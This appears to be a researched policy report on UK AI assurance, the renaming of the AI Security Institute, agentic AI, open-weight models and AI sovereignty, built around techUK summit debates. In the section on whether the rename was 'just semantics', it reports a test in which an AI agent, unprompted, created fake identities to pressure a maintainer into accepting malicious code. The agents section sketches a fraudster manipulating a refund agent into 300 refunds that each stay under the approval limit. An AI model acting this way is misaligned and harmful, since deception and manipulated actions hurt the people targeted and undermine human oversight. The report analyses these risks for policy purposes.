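The government promised a consortium to build the profession, and Narayan launched it in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the work, and the other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year, including a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a framework of the skills practitioners need, and requirements on the information they should be able to see.

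The consortium soon lost DSIT, which had convened it, but kept a senior supporter in Kanishka Narayan, who became the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister (Stanciuc, 2026). At techUK's December 2026 summit, four practitioners were to compare the consortium's progress with their own experience. In the programme, techUK described the code and the skills framework as moving "from ambition to delivery", but also asked whether assurance was the answer to building trust at all. That was a more open question than it had put in 2024, when it looked forward to 2025 as the year of AI assurance.

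Firms that already want a certificate can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS has been developing accreditation for the bodies that issue these certificates, and ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* describes a further standard on the skills and independence those bodies need. This makes the certificate more reliable, but it still covers only how the supplier manages AI.

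### Who gains from a larger market

The government has promoted assurance as an industry as well as a safeguard. DSIT's market study of November 2024 valued the industry at £1.01 billion and forecast £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later, the roadmap put the 2035 figure at £18.8 billion, if Britain removed the barriers to adopting AI. Over eleven years, the first forecast implies growth of about 18% a year and the second about 30%. Because the forecast nearly tripled so quickly, it is a poor guide to how large the market will be.

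Several people who discuss assurance at the summit work for organisations that sell it. Michaela Coetsee, who spoke on the 2025 assurance panel, works for Advai, which sells AI testing and monitoring. In 2026 Advai sponsored the summit, and its chief executive, David Sully, was listed on the panel about British leadership on trust. KPMG, an audit and consulting firm, sponsored the 2024 summit and supplied a speaker. BSI sells algorithm audits and dataset testing, and is now helping to design the profession that would do such work.

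techUK has a stake too. It leads the consortium's Industry Advisory Group, and in techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) it promised to connect companies that build assurance tools with companies that buy AI. It reported there that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly want evidence of assurance, which some of its own members sell.

The sellers of AI assurance may still be right. They know the work better than most people and have made some of the frankest remarks about its weaknesses. But they have little reason to ask whether a given system needs an audit, or whether banning it would protect people better.

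### Users first or rules first

People on both sides of the argument spoke on a panel at the 2025 summit. Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff who now works on policy for the AI developer Anthropic, said that Britain should not "rush toward regulation" before people fully understood what the technology can do. (Computer Weekly's *Digital Ethics Summit 2025* calls him Liam Booth, while techUK lists him as Lord Liam Booth-Smith.) He welcomed the government's work on assurance, but argued that Britain could not have a world-leading assurance market unless enough people used AI and wanted to buy assurance for it.

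Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, wanted to "take a massive step back" and regulate first. She objected that if everyone in the market chooses what to assure against, nobody can compare the results. She said only proper regulation could settle what good looks like in settings such as schools, policing or employment.

Booth-Smith's point about users is true, since nobody buys an audit of a system that nobody uses, but use alone does not guarantee demand. In 2022, recruitment firms were already using AI for purposes that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation considered high-risk, yet they named lack of demand as one of their most pressing barriers to assurance. The centre found that the need to comply with present and future regulation was a key driver of assurance, along with reputation and the hope of a competitive advantage.

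Booth-Smith said that assurance would give organisations the confidence to use AI, and Narayan told the same summit that ethical worries among business leaders were a major barrier to adoption. If companies are waiting for assurance before they use AI, an assurance market that depends on AI users for demand will grow slowly. Regulation could create that demand sooner, as could a large buyer such as the government.

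His case for waiting has some support in the 2022 evidence. Companies were reluctant to pay for checks that might not fit future rules, so a hasty law that Parliament soon had to rewrite could also put them off. But delay discourages them for the same reason. In September 2026 Narayan told MPs that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and a company can learn very little from that about which checks it will need in two years' time.

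Booth-Smith also said that global firms like Anthropic would prefer to follow the strictest standards among the countries where they operate. If they do, a British law no stricter than those standards should cost them fairly little. Anthropic has an interest in how Britain regulates AI, but that doesn't make his argument about demand any better or worse.

The first part of Marcus's argument is well supported. In 2022 the centre reported that assurance firms might use different metrics and techniques, which made it hard for buyers to choose between them. Three years later the government accepted in its roadmap that it was unclear which standards AI systems, and the people assuring them, should meet. Without clear standards, a supplier can choose a measure that its tool passes, as the CV example shows.

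Her claim that only regulation can fix this is too strong, because some measures don't need an act of Parliament. Standards bodies can agree on how to measure bias, and a buyer can write a required level of accuracy into a contract. Alice Schoenauer Sebag of the AI company Cohere told the 2024 summit that MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, was building a shared vocabulary of risks from which it could develop common tests.

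The centre's comparison of sectors gives a little evidence of what a regulator adds, because finance has a dedicated regulator and recruitment does not. Respondents in finance ranked lack of demand as a medium priority, while those in recruitment ranked it high, as Marcus would expect. But finance also ranked regulatory uncertainty as a high priority, so having a regulator had not made the rules clear. Each sector ranked only its own problems, and the recruitment sample was smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence.

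A better way to judge the dispute is to ask who suffers when a system fails. If the CV tool picks people who can't do the job, the company that bought it loses money, so it has good reason to demand a serious test even if no law requires one. If the tool unfairly rejects qualified women, most of the loss falls on applicants, who never see the contract and may never learn why they were rejected. The company has much less reason to look hard for that problem, and some reason to accept any certificate that protects its reputation. Voluntary assurance can probably do a lot about tools that pick unsuitable people, but when tools reject people unfairly, someone other than the buyer and seller has to decide what applicants are owed. Existing equality and data protection law already does part of this, so applicants can have some legal protection without a new AI law.

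In the meantime, Marcus's Ada Lovelace Institute has published *Going pro* (2025), on turning the assurance industry into a profession, and then joined the consortium that is trying to do so. This is consistent with her position, since better auditors would be useful under any set of rules.

### What testing and audit can't settle

Regulation would leave several technical problems unsolved. Melissa Heikkilä, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, told the 2024 summit that "no one can agree how to do a proper audit". Companies had their own definitions, and too little openness about their systems made it harder to agree on common ones. A law that required audits without saying what they involve could force companies to carry them out without an agreed method.

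A year later Stacie Hoffmann of the NPL, the national measurement laboratory, said that there were plenty of testing tools but still no overarching framework for good testing. She did not expect a single test to fill the gap, because a suitable test depends on where and how people use the system. This complicates Marcus's proposal but doesn't defeat it, because an employment regulator could specify what evidence a recruiter must hold without prescribing one test for every tool.

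Coetsee was concerned that AI systems change after testing. If the CV supplier updates its model in March, a test from January describes a tool the company no longer uses. The applicants may also change, even if the software stays the same. Coetsee therefore wanted continuous monitoring. Her employer sells it, but her reasoning is sound regardless of that interest. The government raised a related problem in its roadmap, warning that certification is static and can make it harder for assurance firms to update their methods.

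She also advised buyers to run a small pilot on their own data before they commit. She said too many were still "buying AI off of pitch decks". A pilot would show the company how the CV tool handles its real applicants, which no general certificate can do. It would be less useful for finding rare failures, since a few weeks of applications may not contain any.

Auditors also need access to information, which the government found they often struggle to get because their clients worry about commercial secrets, security and privacy. Some auditors can examine the inner workings of a model, while others see only documents. One technical remedy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an evaluator can examine a system without exposing confidential material. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted the idea. The consortium's work on access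 may help too, but its code is voluntary, and an auditor whose client refuses to share the training data can do little except decline the job or report the refusal. A legal power could require the client to give access, which a professional code can't do.

In its programme for 2026, techUK described a shift "from model assurance to mission assurance". This raised a broader doubt about whether the field had concentrated on individual models and neglected the systems around them and the consequences of using them. A CV tool could pass every bias test, however accurate the tests, and still contribute to unfair hiring if the company advertises its jobs mainly to men, or if a busy manager reads only the first ten names on the list.

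Mission assurance would catch more, but it is harder to carry out because only the customer can see how its own managers use the list, while a supplier can test its model once for many customers. BCS notes that no single regulatory requirement specifies who within an organisation is responsible for AI assurance. Mission assurance would give most of that responsibility to the customer.

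## From AI safety to AI security, agents and national control

Assurance firms check AI mainly for the companies that build or buy it. The government tests frontier models itself through AISI, which ministers renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when they also announced that it would not work on some subjects. Speakers at techUK's summit have since argued about what the change meant. They have also discussed related worries about agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and about Britain's dependence on models that other countries control.

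### What AISI would leave out

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, a few days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

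The government was unclear about whether this was a change. Kyle spoke of a "renewed focus" and promised in the same sentence that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* disagreed, saying the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope after committing to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute.

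Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere, through AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports socio-technical remedies for discrimination. DSIT announced the challenge's results at that December's summit, with projects in higher education, finance, healthcare and recruitment. This work may well be useful, but it differs from examining each new frontier model for bias, and Kyle did not name anyone who would do that.

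In the same letter, Kyle kept one of Bletchley's main concerns, warning that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that nobody yet knew how large those risks were. The new remit kept this uncertain risk but dropped bias, which was already doing harm, even though "security" sounds more practical than "safety".

### Was it "just semantics"?

A panel at the December 2025 summit discussed whether the move from safety to security was "just semantics". According to techUK, most of the panel thought so. Panellists from industry and research agreed that the work had not fundamentally changed, and that new capabilities drove it more than new words did. They pointed out that international AI summits had discussed cyber-attacks and weapons all along. They also found the debate rather artificial outside English. (German, for example, has one word, *Sicherheit*,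 for both.)

AISI's representatives took part and said that their work was changing because people were adopting AI so quickly and for so many uses. Their new emphasis was resilience, which means preparing for AI failures and recovering from them as well as trying to prevent them. AISI's staff know its work better than outsiders do, but they also have a reason to play down a change that critics have attacked. techUK's summary doesn't attribute the panel's views to named speakers, so it is hard to tell how far the consensus reflected AISI's own view.

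The majority was probably right about tests of dangerous capabilities. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its cyber tests had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The agent used fake online identities it had created to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the code and refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not have faced the same conditions. But nobody had specifically prompted the agent to deceive anyone. The incident involved both a security problem, the attack on the project, and a safety problem, the unprompted deception, so investigators would have to do the same work whether it was called safety or security.

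Bias is a harder case for the majority. If a frontier model gave worse medical advice to people who write in poor English, and millions of people used it, the harm could be large even with no attacker or hostile state involved. The government has already said that this sort of problem is not AISI's focus, so the public could expect less of the institute after February 2025, even if no researcher was reassigned.

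The panel came close to making this objection. Its legal and policy experts said that "safety" makes policymakers think of human extinction, while "security" makes them think of cyber-attacks and infrastructure, which they find easier to act on. But the panel agreed that talk of security can hide the effects on people, and that "safety" draws more attention to how errors hurt users. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the two words mean the same thing. If the choice of word affects which victims officials think about, it will probably also affect what they fund.

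The distinction may matter less in future. The AI Security Institute, now in the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to include bias again. techUK's 2026 programme uses both the old name and the new one.

### Agents and who answers for them

Delegates at the 2024 summit expected 2025 to be the "year of diffusion", when organisations would put existing AI into everyday use. Computer Weekly did not mention agents in its report on the event. By December 2025 the discussion had moved on to agents, meaning AI that acts for its users, and techUK listed "unresolved questions" about oversight, accountability and liability. Rumman Chowdhury asked how people would explain their preferences to such a system and where humans would fit in. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted clear boundaries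 between human control and decisions made by AI.

Those boundaries are difficult to draw. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a manager has to approve any refund above £200. Over one weekend, a fraudster persuades the agent to grant 300 refunds of £190 each. The shop loses £57,000, although the agent never breaks the rule. The shop bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. The model's developer can say that it never sold a refund system, the software firm that the shop chose the limit, and the shop that it could not have foreseen the problem. The manager could check every refund, but then the agent would save very little time.

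The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. techUK's *Is your organisation ready for agentic AI* reports that the forum considers fragmented accountability one of the top emerging concerns about agents. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a discussion paper and does not set policy. techUK wants a fair division of liability along the chain of companies that build and use AI. Its members work at many points in that chain, so they are unlikely to agree on what is fair.

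techUK's article on readiness treats an agent much like a new employee. A company should watch what it does, limit where it can act, control its budget and be able to stand it down. A company without such controls has a gap that is "organisational, rather than technical". This is useful advice, and a daily cap on total refunds would have saved the shop most of its money. But AISI's test suggests that part of the gap is technical. Few managers would think of forbidding a new employee to invent people and use them to pressure a stranger.

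User supervision offers no protection when the user is a criminal. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes agentic ransomware, which can adapt during an attack. The remaining checks are the victim's defences and any control the model's developer still has.

techUK's *Scaling responsible adoption of agentic AI* predicted that agents, including fleets that coordinate their work, would shape the next phase of AI in 2026. The programme for that year's summit listed "an era of agentic AI" among the new questions for digital ethics and returned to agents in the closing panel. No session title mentioned agents, so techUK seems to have treated them as a theme for the whole day.

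### Open models and the case against them

A developer keeps a closed model on servers it controls, so it can refuse a suspicious request, ban a user, correct a fault for everyone or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer can't recall those copies, and a user with the right skills can retrain one to stop it refusing harmful requests.

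This is the main security argument against open models, and it gets stronger as models become more capable. Narayan touched on it in 2025, when he said that the shift towards open-weight models called for different governance because so many more people would be running them. Kyle had already told AISI to test models "open or closed", because "a security risk is a security risk". The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* confirms that the institute tests some open-source models. Testers can persuade a developer to hold a model back before release, but can only warn people once the weights are public.

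Speakers at the summit have mostly defended open models. Alex Chambers of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital said in 2023 that big technology companies were waging a "war on open source" because they saw it as a competitive threat, Computer Weekly reported. He worried that a government consultation would mean asking "a bunch of incumbents" whether they wanted change. Chambers had an interest too, since venture capital firms do well when small companies can challenge large ones.

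Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the open-source Firefox browser, told the 2024 summit that there was "no evidence or data" for calling open models dangerous. She cited a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. But the agency had concluded only that there was too little evidence to decide whether restrictions were warranted, and it did not rule out future restrictions. Griffin argued more convincingly that a closed model isn't safer merely because outsiders can't examine it.

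The 2025 panel on open and closed models began by questioning the two categories. Matthew Squire of the software firm Fuzzy Labs said that most supposedly open models offer only their weights, according to Computer Weekly. Their developers withhold the data and code, so Squire placed most models towards the closed end of a spectrum. Rowley Adams of EthicAI argued that outsiders can probe an open model properly, but that verifying a closed one is "impossible".

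That is too strong, because AISI tests closed models with their developers' agreement. Squire's point also weakens the case for openness as usually practised. Someone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but an auditor also needs the data to know what the model learned from. Releasing only the weights therefore creates most of the security risk while providing only part of the transparency.

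Jakob Mokander of the Tony Blair Institute gave a better reason to want open models. He said having none might be the greater risk, because it would leave power with governments or one or two large companies. Six months later, the US government showed how it could use such power.

### The models America switched off

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Officials cited national security, having learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness minor and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier releases. Computer Weekly's *US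 suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that more than 80 cyber security leaders signed a letter supporting the company.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with checks on users' nationality, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to restrict GPT 5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

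The order took effect so quickly because Anthropic still controlled access to its models. This control is the great advantage of a closed model for someone worried about misuse, but it is also the main danger for a British company that relies on the model every day. Washington couldn't have recalled an open-weight model that the company had already downloaded.

Speakers had warned the 2024 summit about this dependence. Griffin called cloud computing "a major geopolitical, strategic issue" because a handful of American companies held so much power. Alex Krasodomski of the think tank Chatham House argued for "public AI". He thought governments should build AI services as well as regulate them, because they could not strike a fair bargain with the giant companies their populations depended on. He didn't think Britain had to follow Sweden, Switzerland and Singapore, which were building national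 models, but said its government needed enough technical skill to negotiate better.

Chloe MacEwen, who handles UK government affairs at Microsoft, saw the cloud as a strength. Microsoft was spending £2.5 billion in Britain over three years, partly to more than double the size of its data centres there. Her point is compatible with Griffin's, because a foreign company's data centre gives Britain computing capacity without giving it control. An analysis reported in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world’s most advanced AI* found that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity and has sovereign control over about 0.1%. If the owners or their governments restricted access, Britain could lose the use of servers on its own soil.

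In 2025 Griffin asked whether the government wanted British businesses to build AI or rent it, and said that they were renting it. According to techUK's summary of her panel, Britain was behind the other G7 countries on open-source AI, and those countries were behind China. A British company that turned to open models to escape American control might therefore end up using a Chinese one. The company would keep its copy of the model, but it would have to trust a developer that may not have published the training data.

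After the June order, Baroness Kidron asked the government in the House of Lords whether reliance on American companies had become a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that Britain would build up technologies "that no one else can do without". Her answer resembles Krasodomski's argument about bargaining power, but the plan would do little for a customer who lost access tomorrow. Mary Mesaglio of the consultancy Gartner suggested a cheaper approach, designing systems so that an organisation can replace one model with another.

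Others wanted the UK to have more control over the AI it uses. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, thought the UK needed its own AI. *After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty* (Giacomelli, 2026) argued for operational control of the AI behind public services. The government had a £1.1 billion plan for AI sovereignty, which SC Media UK covered in *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*.

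### What techUK planned for December 2026

techUK published its main summaries of the 2022 and 2025 summits about two weeks after each event. For the summit of 2 December 2026 the best guide is its programme, which sets out what the organisers planned and cannot show what anyone said.

In the programme, techUK described "the events of the summer", without naming them, as the starkest demonstration yet of AI's potential and power. The opening panel was to discuss what they meant for digital ethics and what the summit's community had missed over ten years. The panel description also mentions "geopolitical moves to control access" to the most powerful models, which fits the American order, though techUK didn't say it meant that order.

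A second panel was to consider whether regulating frontier models was "the right lever to pull", or whether Britain would do better with voluntary standards, testing facilities, talent and investment. The speakers included Lord Clement-Jones and Andrew Strait, who had both criticised the government in 2023 for waiting to regulate. Strait had since worked at AISI and left. The panel's description mentions an "anticipated bill", although the government had not introduced one.

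This choice is less stark than techUK made it sound, since a law requiring independent tests would also bring work to British testing firms. The timing of a law is a harder problem. *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* (techUK, 2026) describes a dilemma in which a government that acts too early may lock in policies that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

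techUK also wrote that some bodies and initiatives had come to an end, possibly leaving gaps. It did not name these either. DSIT had closed in July, but the programme doesn't mention it as an example. Williamson, Kate Jones of the DRCF and an official from DBIST were to look for jobs that no institution was doing. Testing frontier models for bias would be a good candidate.

Other sessions returned to AI's effects on people, which the 2025 panel feared the term "security" would hide. A trade union leader and a philosopher were among the speakers due to debate AI's effects on work, relationships and the environment. The Ada Lovelace Institute planned a workshop on putting things right after AI causes harm, because it thought discussion was still too focused on predicting risks.

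The programme also gave fifteen minutes to the Geneva AI Summit of 2027, the next in the series that began at Bletchley. Andrin Eichin, the Swiss government's delegate for Geneva, was to explain the summit's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and how it would build on the earlier meetings. The series has broadened since Bletchley. Martin Tisné, an envoy for the Paris summit, told techUK's audience in 2024 that the organisers wanted to steer AI "towards collaboration, rather than competition". techUK's *AI Impact Summit* lists safe and trusted AI as one of seven areas of focus at the Indian summit of February 2026.

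Krasodomski had told the 2024 summit that rivalry between America and China made any agreement beyond technical safety measures unlikely. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) called on Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, with American and Chinese support. The two positions are consistent if such guardrails count as technical safety measures. They could fit Geneva's theme, but techUK's description of Eichin's session does not mention loss of control.
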